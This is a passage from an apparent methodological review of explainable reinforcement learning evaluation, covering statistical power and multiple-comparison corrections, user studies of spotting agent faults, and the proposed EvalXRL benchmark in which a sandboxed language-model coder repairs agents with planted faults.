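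The number of groups also affects how many participants a study needs. *Explanation Navigator* aimed for 53 people in each of six conditions, which was calculated to give 80% power to detect a medium effect when testing for any difference among three conditions. When comparing just two conditions, 53 people per group give 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.55 or larger. Brysbaert gives an example in which standard software calculates a sample size of 82 people in each of three groups, but only 49% of simulated studies of that size reproduce the full pattern of differences between the groups.

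Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022. About 88% gave no reason for their sample size, and 88% of the 126 purely quantitative studies reported no power analysis. Yet 68% of all the papers made at least one claim about people or users in general. Studies that justified their sample size tended to be larger.

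Some studies leave out more basic details. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 papers that tested their claims on people, and 13 of those didn't report the number of participants. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends reporting how many people were in each group, how researchers recruited and paid them, exactly what each group received, which variant of a statistical test they used, and how they checked its assumptions.

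### Testing many differences at once

A benchmark with four explanation methods and five faults produces 20 comparisons with the no-explanation baseline. If no explanation had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30. The threshold becomes 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, so only the first result is significant. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it makes real effects harder to detect. With five comparisons, a study needs about 96 users per group to detect d = 0.5, instead of 64 with a single comparison.

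The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. To keep this rate at or below 5% in the example, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.01, the second with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The fourth value, 0.035, is below its threshold of 0.04 and the fifth is above 0.05, so the first four results are significant.

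Bonferroni is better for claiming that a particular method works, since one false positive would make the claim wrong. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for searching many combinations to find results worth following up. Rachum and colleagues plan to use it when they look for methods that make repairs worse.

Neither correction works if researchers run many tests and mention only some of them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that researchers reporting AI evaluations state which hypotheses and analyses they specified in advance and how they handled multiple comparisons. Brysbaert describes a simulation of experiments that crossed two factors, as an XRL study might cross behaviour summaries with saliency maps. Both factors and their interaction had real, medium-sized effects. With only 10 people per group, 71% of the experiments found at least one significant effect, but only 4% found all three.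 Researchers who ran such studies would usually have something to publish, but their papers would disagree about what works.

### When no difference appears

A non-significant result can mean that an explanation makes no difference, or that the study was too small to detect one. Suppose 20 developers use a new explanation, 20 work without it, and the measured lift is 0.05. With the same spread between developers as before, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.37. The study hasn't shown that the explanation is useless, because the true lift could be larger than method A's 0.25, though it could also be negative.

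An equivalence test checks whether any real effect is too small to matter. Researchers first choose the smallest effect they would care about. For instance, if a developer needs an hour to learn a method, a lift below 0.1 might not justify the time. The researchers then test whether the true lift is above −0.1 and whether it is below 0.1. If both tests are significant, they can conclude that the explanation has no effect of practical importance. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen limits (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). For the 40 developers, the interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.32, so the result is inconclusive.

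Showing that an effect is negligible takes a large study. In this example, a lift of 0.1 corresponds to d = 0.2, and Brysbaert says the study needs about 430 people per group. With that many developers and a measured lift of 0.02, the 90% interval would run from −0.04 to 0.08, which is within the limits. In a very large study, an effect can be both statistically significant and too small to matter. With 2,000 developers per group and a measured lift of 0.04, the 95% interval would exclude 0, but the 90% interval would still be within the limits.

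The conclusion depends on where researchers set the equivalence limits, and wide limits make equivalence easy to show. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends setting them in advance. Tomek and colleagues ask researchers to state and justify them prominently, and consider such judgement unavoidable when interpreting a result.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer to avoid significance tests, because they reduce a result to yes or no, and recommend reporting the size of a difference with an interval around it. For task-grounded evaluation, this should be an interval for the lift itself. If researchers report a separate interval for each group, readers may take any overlap to mean that there is no difference, although an interval for the difference could still exclude 0.

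### Averaging over different faults

An average over tasks can hide what a developer most needs to know. Suppose experimenters test methods C and D on two planted faults and measure these lifts:

| | Discount of 0.3 | Clipped rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method C | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Method D | 0.00 | +0.40 | +0.20 |

Each method is very useful for one fault and useless for the other, although their averages make them look interchangeable and mildly useful. C is the better choice for a developer who suspects that the agent is short-sighted, while a developer who doesn't know what is wrong might want both.

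Statisticians call this pattern, in which the effect of the method depends on the fault, an interaction. Detecting one often takes more data than detecting a simple difference. If an explanation has an effect of d = 0.5 on one fault and none on another, showing that it works on the first fault takes 64 people in each of two groups, while showing that the two effects differ takes about 126 people in each of four groups.

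Averages can also mislead when one task has extreme scores. In the standard scoring for Atari games, a random agent gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Agarwal and colleagues point out that two algorithms scored above 50 in James Bond, which raised their averages over 55 games. The median, by contrast, can stay the same even if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half the games. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest.

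The interquartile mean is less suitable for comparing explanations. Suppose a method has a lift of 0.8 on one fault out of eight and no effect on the other seven. Its average lift is 0.1, but its median and interquartile mean are both 0, because neither reflects the one fault it helps with. A single extreme score is a distraction when evaluating an algorithm that is supposed to play every game well, but it may be the reason to use an explanation method. Researchers should therefore report the lift on each fault as well as any overall figure.

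Agarwal and colleagues also recommend two ways of comparing methods that show more than an average. A performance profile gives the share of runs that score above each possible value, so readers could see how many repairs left the agent worse than before and how many restored it almost completely. The probability of improvement is the chance that one method beats another on a randomly chosen task. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it for algorithms whose developers had claimed an improvement over earlier work, and for several it was only 50% to 70%. This measure ignores the size of the improvement, so it would rank a method with tiny gains on most faults above one with large gains on a few.

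They use a stratified bootstrap to put an interval around any of these figures. For each task, a computer draws runs at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original experiment. It calculates the overall score, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In their tests on Atari games, the intervals were good with 10 runs per task but too narrow with three. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of method and fault. In a study with people, the computer should draw whole participants instead of single answers, since answers from one person are related.

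Because the procedure always uses the same tasks, the interval applies only to the faults in the experiment. A method could have a precisely measured lift on eight planted faults and still not help users with a ninth.

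## Do explanations help people find and fix an agent's faults?

Someone debugging an agent has to notice a fault, identify its cause, and then make the agent perform better. On Treasure Grid, a developer might notice that the agent keeps taking small treasures, trace this to a discount factor of 0.3, then raise the discount factor and retrain the agent. Most XRL experiments on faults do not include the repair step.

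A person may notice, name or repair an agent's fault without being able to do all three. A volunteer may work out that an agent cannot see part of the screen without knowing how to fix this. A developer may improve an agent without knowing what is wrong with it. If the reward for the large treasure rose from 10 to 500, the short-sighted agent would value it at 0.3⁵ × 500, or about 1.2, from six moves away, and would prefer it to a small treasure one move away. The agent would do better from that square, but its discount factor would still be wrong, and from seven moves away it would go back to taking the small treasure.

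### Noticing where an agent is weak

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which frogs cross a busy road and then a river by jumping from log to log. They tuned one agent to play well. They let another see cars from much further away, which made it so cautious that it ran out of moves 3,027 times in 2,000 games, compared with 14 times for the tuned agent. They punished the third 50 times as heavily as the others for dying in the river, and it never got past the first level because it never jumped in.

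The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of 11 kinds of video summary. Some summaries showed situations the agent met often or rarely, others showed moments when it predicted it would do well or badly, and several mixed these. Participants watched all three agents side by side and believed they were seeing different players each time. They marked where each player spent its time and where it needed practice, and rated how far it could get and whether it needed help.

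No kind of summary gave people an accurate picture of every agent. Clips showing only moments when the agents predicted poor results led people to underrate the best agent and see too little difference between the three. Mixing common and rare situations worked fairly well. Including one clip of every type worked less well and left people the least confident in their answers.

The scoring has a flaw that affects the agent with the fear of water. Sequeira and Gervasio compared people's answers about where the agent needed practice with the number of deaths in each part of the game. This agent never died in the river because it never entered it, so the scoring treated it as needing no practice there, even though it could not jump onto logs. A participant who spotted this weakness would have lost accuracy. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the mismatch between people's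 answers and the deaths was between 0.44 and 0.80 for this agent, whichever summary they saw, and some of that mismatch may come from the scoring.

Every participant saw summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them were better than ordinary footage. The questions were also about where an agent was weak, not why, so someone who saw that an agent avoided the river would still not know whether to change its vision or its rewards.

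Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, asked developers to spot individual bad decisions. Their system, LangXRL, hides one object at a time from the agent and measures how much the agent's choice of action changes. It then fills in a sentence with the most influential object, for example, that the agent saw a pedestrian moving to the right and braked to avoid them. Users can also edit what the agent observed earlier and see how its behaviour changes. The comparison method produced plain text and was trained on explanations written by people.

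Wu and colleagues studied seven developers and seven end users of the developers' models. They overrode the agent's decision at ten steps in each of two tasks, driving and a StarCraft II battle, and asked the developers to report anything abnormal. With LangXRL, the developers found 61 of the 70 altered driving decisions (ten for each developer), or 87.1%. With the comparison method, the figure was 66.2%, which does not match any whole number out of 70.

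The same seven people used both methods, and Wu and colleagues do not report varying the order, so practice may have helped with whichever method came second. An overridden decision is also an unusual fault, because the policy did not choose the action and a truthful explanation of the policy may not fit it. People can use that mismatch to detect the fault. One developer described doing this, finding the explanations of normal decisions logical and those of abnormal decisions illogical. When the policy itself is at fault, there may be no mismatch, because its reasons and actions can both be bad and still agree.

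### A Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) wanted a fault that people could not detect just by watching the agent play. They tested agents that played Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at approaching aliens. An agent that could see only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding behind barriers, so both faults were obvious. The researchers chose an agent that could not see its own ship but scored nearly as well as a normal agent.

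Their method takes a moment in the game and generates an image of a slightly different moment in which the agent would have acted differently. In the images for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, because its position didn't influence the agent's actions. Examples in *GANterfactual-RL* show the same sign of this fault in another agent. Two different methods left the ship in place even when they had to make that agent do the opposite of its original action, but they sometimes changed the ship for a normal agent.

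Thirty people saw the generated images, and another 30 saw real frames from a library of 25 million, each chosen as the nearest match in which the agent had acted differently. Everyone first watched both agents play a full game, said which one had faulty sensors, and chose whether the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers were what it could not detect. They then studied 20 explanations, saw a chart of their judgements of them, and answered both questions again.

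| | Generated images, before | Generated images, after | Real frames, before | Real frames, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Also named what it could not see | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

The rise from 57% to 90% that Rachum and colleagues quote compares the same 30 people before and after they saw explanations. Nobody answered a second time without having seen explanations, so the rise doesn't show how much the explanations helped. People may also improve because they have thought about the question for longer.

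The difference between the two groups is better evidence. Both groups went through the same steps and started at similar levels, and at the end 27 of 30 people with generated images picked the flawed agent, compared with 14 of 30 with real frames. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001 on a standard test of two proportions). But the real frames may have misled people. Accuracy in that group fell by 16 points, although the fall was not significant (p = 0.14). If they did mislead people, the gap exaggerates how much the generated images would help someone who otherwise had no explanation. One passage in the paper says the real frames significantly helped people identify the flawed agent, which contradicts the decline shown in its table of results.

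The real frames were often very different from the original moment, with extra aliens or a ship in a new place, so people could not tell which change mattered. They were also realistic, whereas the generated images were sometimes blurred or missing a shot. All 60 participants said they found the explanations useful, including those in the group that became less accurate.

Participants found it harder to name the fault than to notice it, even though they were told that one of the two agents had faulty sensors and that the missing object was one of four. Random guessing would get both the agent and the object right 12.5% of the time. With real frames, 17% of participants got both right, barely better than chance. With generated images, 60% did, but a developer facing an unfamiliar agent would not have a list of four possible causes.

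### Searching recorded play for a trigger

Apart from LangXRL's editing feature, the experiments described so far limited people to the material they were given. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built ASQ-IT, a system that lets users request clips of particular behaviour, and tested it on a debugging task.

The user fills in drop-down menus that describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. In a motorway game, for example, a user might ask to see the agent start in lane 1 behind another car, stay behind a car throughout, and finish in lane 4. The system turns this into a formula in a logic for describing sequences:

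(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

Here ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step", and U means "until". The system scans recordings of the agent's play until it reaches a point where a matching clip could end, then works backwards to find where the clip starts. It doesn't require information about how the agent works.

The menus for the motorway game allow 30,000 queries, but they cover only what the designers anticipated. In a first study with 40 people recruited online, participants wanted to specify the agent's speed and its distance from other cars, which the menus did not include. Rachum and colleagues point out in *BXRL* that each condition is either true or false, so users cannot ask about behaviour that varies by degree. Most people in the first study could match queries to clips and descriptions, and about 90% correctly answered four of the six questions. Nearly all the wrong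 answers came from confusing the positions of the cars or overlooking the conditions on the middle of the clip.

The debugging study involved 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which offered 40 clips in order of importance. The faulty agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then switched to a policy aimed at hitting other cars. Participants had to identify the condition that triggered the switch.

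Participants first practised on a different agent by choosing its trigger from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users chose correctly, usually by querying each option in turn. The HIGHLIGHTS users could not choose what to watch, so they mostly picked the option that appeared most often. Participants then watched two clips of the colliding agent and suggested what its trigger might be. Next, they used their assigned system to test their suggestions and gave a final answer. An exact answer earned three points, a partly correct answer earned one point, and an unrelated answer earned none. At the suggestion stage, including the exact trigger among several guesses earned two points.

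| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first suggestions | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.88 | 1.40 |
| Exact trigger in final answer | 4 people | 1 person |
| Average clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

The HIGHLIGHTS users did better at the start, before either system had shown them anything about this agent, since both groups based their first suggestions on the same two clips. Amitai and colleagues say that the groups are too small for a statistical test and that the difference may be unrelated to the systems. They note that HIGHLIGHTS users based their suggestions on the examples from the practice task, which happened to be of the right form. Three ASQ-IT users instead proposed things like the agent's speed or its regret about an earlier action. The scoring may also have favored the HIGHLIGHTS users, because offering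 two suggestions made it easier to include the right one, and four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users did this but only two of the eight ASQ-IT users.

To test a suggestion, users need clips that could prove it wrong. One ASQ-IT user suspected that the agent lost control when it was above another car in lane 2. They requested clips of that situation and saw the agent lose control. They then requested clips of the agent above a car in any lane, and later tested whether being in lane 2 was enough on its own. Another user started with an unrelated idea about cars speeding up, ran nine queries, watched 72 clips and identified the exact trigger. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first suggestions. Four of those six improved their scores, and the other two scored the same as before.

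HIGHLIGHTS users could only keep watching and hope a useful clip would appear. Three found the correct trigger but gave it up for a vaguer answer. One said that even 100 more clips would not help, because they needed to refute their idea but kept seeing the same behaviour. The clips also tended to show the moments just before a crash, which didn't always include the trigger.

This is a plausible account of why querying helps, but the scores alone provide little support for it. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users and one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users gave exact answers, a difference that could easily arise if the systems were equally good (p = 0.56 on Fisher's exact test). The change from first to final score favours ASQ-IT partly because of the scoring rules. Participants who first scored two points for offering several guesses had to choose one at the end, so their score could only rise to three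 or fall. This applied to three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users but only one of the eight ASQ-IT users. The first author also sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have affected how persistently they tested their ideas.

ASQ-IT is much like a search engine for raw video, and the study had no group that could skip through ordinary recordings. ASQ-IT's advantage over HIGHLIGHTS may therefore come from letting people choose what to watch, which a simpler tool might also do. A developer who finds what triggers a fault, such as being in lane 2 above another car, would also still have to find out what in the agent's training caused it.

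### Changing the agent

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, studied repair using a clone of Super Mario Bros. The agent explains its decisions through sentence templates, and users give it their preferences through the same templates. According to Amitai and colleagues, users can pause a long video of the agent at any moment and ask why it chose that action. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that the approach is effective for diagnosing and repairing the agent's behaviour.

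The claim concerns the whole interface, because users also make changes through the explanation. Without the templates, they could not make the repair, so a fair no-explanation baseline would need to give them another way to do it. Repair here means fitting the agent's behaviour to a user's preferences, so a repaired agent could satisfy its user and still earn a lower return than before.

LangXRL provides the clearest numbers. When developers used it to flag driving decisions, changing those decisions raised the agents' win rate from 20.6% to 62.3%. Changing the decisions they flagged with the comparison method improved performance by 25.7%, but Wu and colleagues do not say whether this is a relative gain or percentage points. They also do not say who made the changes or what the new decisions were. The experimenters had damaged the agents by replacing some of their decisions, so identifying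 which decisions to change was most of the repair. Ordinary faults can rarely be repaired by changing individual decisions. A short-sighted agent, for example, would make the same mistake in the next episode even if someone corrected ten of its moves.

After using each method, participants also controlled a vehicle or a StarCraft unit alongside the agents. They reached their destination in 90.3% of driving episodes after LangXRL and 68.4% after the comparison method. Their StarCraft teams won 65.2% of games after LangXRL and 51.5% after the comparison method. Participants didn't repair the agents, so these results measure how well people worked with them. The paper's abstract reports improvements of 25.1% and 16.9%, which match neither the percentage-point differences (21.9 and 13.7) nor the relative gains (32% and 27%).

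The developers had ideas for fixing the agents. One concluded that the StarCraft agents lost because they ignored anything more than three steps old, and proposed a different type of network. Wu and colleagues do not report trying it. One participant said that a tool for adjusting the agent and watching it learn would be even more useful.

Some of the best evidence that explanations can lead to repairs comes from Wu and colleagues' interviews with ten practitioners before they built LangXRL. One practitioner worked on a self-driving car that kept colliding with other cars at roundabouts. Explanations suggested that it was mistaking roundabouts for junctions and looking for traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another practitioner saw from a saliency map that a StarCraft agent was attending to useless parts of the background. They suspected a misleading reward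 and changed the algorithm, and said this worked. Both policies had real faults, but these are successes recalled by people who regularly use XRL methods, and nobody knows whether the same developers would have found the faults as quickly from video and logs.

Rachum and colleagues also cite LEGIBLE, a 2025 system that raised an agent's cumulative reward in a fast driving game by up to 273% without retraining it. This shows that a diagnosis can lead to a large improvement. However, the figure compares the agent before and after the change, so it does not measure how much an explanation helps a person make such a change.

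### Several methods on the same fault

Sorting the studies by what they measured shows how quickly the evidence thins out:

| Study | Noticing | Naming | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Gervasio | Accuracy varied with the summary and the agent | Not tested | Not tested |
| Olson and colleagues | 90% with generated images, 47% with real frames | 60% and 17% | Not tested |
| Amitai and colleagues | Participants knew the fault | Exact trigger: 4 of 8 with ASQ-IT, 1 of 5 with HIGHLIGHTS | Not tested |
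| Wu and colleagues | 87.1% of altered decisions with LangXRL, 66.2% with the comparison method | Ratings only | Win rate rose from 20.6% to 62.3% after changes to flagged decisions |
| Arzate Cruz and Igarashi | Part of diagnosis | Diagnosis reported as effective | Repair reported as effective |

Olson and colleagues tested two XRL methods on the same planted fault, as did Amitai and colleagues, and Sequeira and Gervasio tested 11 kinds of summary on the same impaired agents. The claim by Rachum and colleagues that no earlier study compared XRL methods on a controlled set of faults is therefore slightly too strong. However, these earlier studies lack a variety of faults and a score based on the repaired agent, and Rachum and colleagues plan to include both in their tests with language models.

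It is important to test methods on a variety of faults because researchers have tended to test each method on a fault that suits it. Images that show which objects affect an agent's choices are well suited to revealing that it cannot see one of them. A search tool is well suited to finding a trigger, and Amitai and colleagues chose their debugging task because they expected repeated exploration to help with it. We can learn little from either result about whether these methods would help users find a wrong discount factor. To distinguish that fault from clipped rewards on Treasure Grid, an ASQ-IT user would need video clips with a small treasure one move away and a large one two moves away. The system could find them only if its menus included distances to treasures and the agent had encountered such a board while being recorded.

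## Can a language model take the user's place in the test?

Comparing several XRL methods by scoring the repaired agents would take many repairs. Rachum and colleagues list nine candidate faults for EvalXRL. Testing four methods and two control conditions on each fault, with six runs of each, would take 324 repair sessions. Every session needs someone who can read training code, run experiments and retrain an agent. Rachum and colleagues propose using a language model because few research groups could pay engineers for this work.

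Their August 2026 paper describes a design and has no results. They call a pilot run the immediate next step, but none appears to be public as of early October 2026.

### How EvalXRL would work

Experimenters first plant a fault in the agent, usually by making a small change to its training code or environment. They then give the faulty agent to a language model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running in a simple program that lets it type commands. Rachum and colleagues call this model the coder. It works in an isolated software container with no internet access. The container holds the environment's source code, the agent's parameters and a package for one XRL method, with papers, documentation, code and analysis tools.

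The coder can run the XRL method, guess at the fault, and rerun the method with different settings to test the guess, as often as the session's budget allows. It then changes the code or the parameters, retrains the agent and submits it. A second container, which the coder cannot open or alter, runs episodes with the submitted agent and computes its normalised score.

The coder doesn't have to name the fault. Rachum and colleagues considered judging from transcripts whether the coder had found the root cause, but they expect these judgements to be subjective and will use them only as notes. They will also count the coder's tool calls as a rough measure of effort.

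| Environment | Candidate faults |
|---|---|
| Treasure Grid | A discount factor of 0.3; clipped rewards; a step penalty that makes hovering near small treasures pay; a large treasure worth 1.5 instead of 10 |
| Datacenter Cooling, a simplified model of server racks and cooling units | Training on summer weather before deployment in winter; a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high; a reward that the agent can exploit by switching settings back and forth |
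| Traffic Light Control, a network of junctions | Training on off-peak traffic before deployment at rush hour; a reward that the agent can exploit by switching the lights back and forth while queues grow |

Rachum and colleagues name seven kinds of XRL method and plan to start with three or four. In the no-explanation baseline, the coder learns that no XRL method is available and works from the code, the parameters and the environment. In the oracle condition, the coder gets a plain description of the fault. They plan to run each combination of method and fault at least six times and will set the final number based on the pilot.

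### Following one fault through

On Treasure Grid, the planted change replaces a discount factor of 0.99 with 0.3. Assume again that an episode ends at the first treasure or pit. A small treasure one move away is worth 1 to either agent. The large treasure is worth 10γⁿ⁻¹ when it is n moves away:

| Moves to the large treasure | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
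| 2 | 9.90 | 3 |
| 3 | 9.80 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 9.61 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 9.51 | 0.02 |

The faulty agent passes up the small treasure only if the large one is at most one move further away. The healthy agent would walk up to 229 extra moves to reach the large one, far more than the board requires. On boards where the large treasure is nearly as close as the small one, the two agents do equally well, so the damage from the fault depends on which boards the experimenters use.

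If the coder has one of the seven methods, this is roughly what it could learn:

| Method | What it would show | Would it rule out clipped rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | From six moves away, the large treasure adds about 0.02 to the value of walking towards it | Yes, because the figure would be about 0.95 with both treasures clipped to 1 |
| Counterfactual analysis | The agent changes course if the large treasure is two moves away instead of six | Yes, if the coder asks about such a board |
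| Action explanations from AXIS, in which a language model queries a simulator | A sentence saying, for example, that the agent chose the small treasure because it was closer | Only if the model simulated a suitable alternative |
| Saliency map | The small treasure affects the decision and the large one does not | No |
| Decision tree | The agent goes for the large treasure only if it is at most one move further away | Yes, if the tree's inputs include distances |
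| Program extraction | The same rule as a few lines of code | Yes, on the same condition |
| Behaviour summary | Mostly moments beside pits | Probably not |

Reward decomposition would even reveal the size of the error, because the large treasure's contribution falls to 0.3 of its previous value with each extra move, and that ratio is the discount factor. HIGHLIGHTS would do badly because it ranks states by the gap in value between the best and worst actions. That gap is at least 5 beside a pit but only about 0.9 where the agent passes up the large treasure for the small one, so the summary might leave out the most informative moment.

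The coder may not need an explanation. It can look up the discount factor in the training code, although Rachum and colleagues say that diagnosing the faults in their study takes reasoning about behaviour and not just inspecting the code. The board is so small that the coder could also calculate the best route from every square and submit those routes as the agent's policy, unless the rules forbid it. If the baseline score is already 0.95, a method's lift cannot exceed 0.05 unless the repaired agent outperforms the healthy one. The agents trained for the wrong season or the wrong traffic are better tests because their code contains no bug.

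Another fault might have no effect on the agent's behavior. Rachum and colleagues expect that cutting the large treasure's value to 1.5 will make the agent stay beside small ones, but it can do that only if it can collect treasure repeatedly. If episodes end at the first treasure, an agent with a discount of 0.99 values a large treasure ten moves away at 1.37, so it still prefers that treasure to an adjacent small one.

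### Three hypotheses and what would refute them

Rachum and colleagues' first hypothesis, H1, is that different methods will help with different faults, so no single ranking describes them. H1 would be refuted if all the methods scored about the same on every fault, or if they differed only in overall strength. Rachum and colleagues do not predict which method will do best.

Their proposed test might not detect the second outcome. Suppose one method scores 0.1 on a hard fault and 0.4 on an easy one, and another scores 0.2 and 0.8. The second method is twice as good on both faults, but its lead is 0.1 on the hard fault and 0.4 on the easy one. The standard calculation treats the difference between those leads as an interaction between method and fault, so the test could support H1 in a case that Rachum and colleagues count against it.

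H2 is that the oracle condition will score high but not always reach 1, because a coder who knows what is wrong may still be unable to fix it. Perfect scores on every fault would refute H2, as would oracle scores barely above the baseline. If the fault is in the discount factor, the coder only has to change one number and retrain, so the oracle score should be close to 1. A coder who learns that a cooling agent was never trained on winter conditions has more work to do. Rachum and colleagues would not count a method that beat the oracle as a refutation.

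According to H3, at least one method will make repairs significantly worse than the baseline on at least one fault. Rachum and colleagues expect this when an explanation correctly reports a symptom but not its cause. For example, a saliency map might correctly show that the agent ignores the large treasure. The coder might conclude that the agent cannot see the treasure, and so spend its budget on the observation code.

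If no combination met the threshold, H3 would fail, but six runs are too few for that result to mean much. One of the tests Rachum and colleagues suggest, the one-tailed Wilcoxon signed-rank test, cannot give a p-value below 1/64, or about 0.016, with six pairs of runs. Four methods and nine faults make 36 combinations, and under the planned Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a single harmful combination would need a p-value of about 0.0014 or lower. With six runs, this test could therefore support H3 only if at least 12 of the 36 combinations did worse than the baseline every time. Ten runs would be enough to detect a single combination that did worse every time. Rachum and colleagues also mention a bootstrap test, which does not have the same fixed limit, but six runs would still be very little data for it.

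### Repair without a user

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) already uses one method, LEGIBLE, to both find and fix weaknesses in an agent's behaviour. LEGIBLE first extracts rules from the agent's recorded play, such as that a Pac-Man agent avoids going north when there is a wall to the north. It then generalises them using symmetries that the researchers supply, so that the rule about north also yields rules about east, south and west. Finally, it forces the agent to obey the new rules and measures the reward. If the reward rises, the agent had learned the behaviour in one situation but not in similar ones, and the new rule describes what it had failed to learn.

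Tappler and colleagues tested LEGIBLE on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Combining the useful rules raised the average reward in all 11, although only slightly at a road intersection. In the largest Pac-Man level with power capsules, the average rose from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, while training the agent for twice as long gave 1,552.4. The biggest gain was in a fast motorway task, where the average rose from 48.1 to 193.8, compared with 74.3 after longer training. Tappler and colleagues report this gain as 273% or 274%, but an increase from 48.1 to 193.8 is 303%.

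A control experiment weakens the motorway result as evidence for the rules. Tappler and colleagues tested random rules that resembled the extracted ones in length and content. On the fast motorway, 20% of the random rule sets significantly improved the agent, compared with 12% of LEGIBLE's. LEGIBLE's rules did better than the random ones in eight of the other tasks, including every Pac-Man level.

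LEGIBLE works without anyone reading its rules, because an algorithm selects and enforces them. A package containing such a tool could therefore earn a high score in EvalXRL even if the coder understood nothing about the agent. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method might raise the repair score without helping the coder understand the agent. Developers who only want a working agent may not mind, but the score would not measure how well the rules explain the agent.

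### Do language models read explanations as people do?

Rachum and colleagues describe the coder as a fairly literal reader. They argue that an explanation method that fails to help the coder is unlikely to help a person, and that one that helps the coder still may not. They therefore regard EvalXRL as a filter, not a substitute for human studies, until someone compares the two.

Earlier attempts to replace participants had mixed results. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study in which people saw explanations of an app's predictions about either whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether a chemical was safe. Seven language models took the participants' place. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's output and stated their confidence. The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical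 conclusions. All seven were closest to people on prediction and furthest from them on confidence.

The agreement also depended on settings with no obvious right choice, such as whether a model could see its earlier answers. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues note that the original study may have been in the models' training data. That study involved neither reinforcement learning nor a repair, so it is weak evidence about whether a coder would fix the same agents a person would.

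In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested many models on a game in which each player requests between 11 and 20 units of money and wins a bonus for requesting exactly one unit less than the opponent. Players' choices indicate how many steps ahead they reason. Nearly all the advanced approaches failed to reproduce the spread of human choices. A benchmark that runs one model six times has a similar weakness, because the runs measure how much that model varies, not how much developers differ.

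*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence about explanations of reinforcement learning agents. Language models explained an agent's decisions in LunarLander, and experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness (whether its logic was correct) and for fidelity. Three language models, in some cases the same ones that wrote the explanations, then scored them as judges, and a majority vote settled each score.

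The judges matched the experts' soundness scores 76.3% of the time. But the experts gave the top score to 148 of the 198 explanations, so a judge that always gave the top score would have matched them 74.7% of the time. The judges correctly identified only one of the 12 explanations that experts scored 1 for soundness, and three of the 20 they scored 1 for fidelity. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, but the figure in the paper's abstract is 0.77.

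Some of the errors came from reading too literally, as when the judges marked "assists rightward movement" as contradicting a description that said the engine increases rightward movement. In other cases they gave full marks to fluent explanations that were partly right and partly vague. The confusion over wording largely disappeared when the judge and writer came from the same family of models, so an explanation method that uses a language model might do better with a coder from the same family.

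These models were judging explanations, not using them. In EvalXRL, the environment determines the score, so fluent writing cannot raise it directly, although it could still lead the coder to pursue the wrong fault. The literal reading matters more because it weakens the case for using EvalXRL as a filter, since a person might still understand a correct explanation that a model rejects over its wording. Similarly, generated images helped people spot the flawed agent in the Space Invaders study by Olson and colleagues, but a coder that handles images badly would have ranked that method low. An explanation can also save a person hours even if it is useless to a coder that has already worked out the same facts from the code.

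### Remembering the fault

Cutting off a model's internet access doesn't remove what it learned in training. Rachum and colleagues expect a coder to have already seen standard reinforcement learning bugs and XRL libraries. In a related field, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied AI agents that investigate how language models work internally. Rachum and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the components of one well-known circuit from memory. Haklay and colleagues warn that memorisation is easy to overlook unless researchers test for it.

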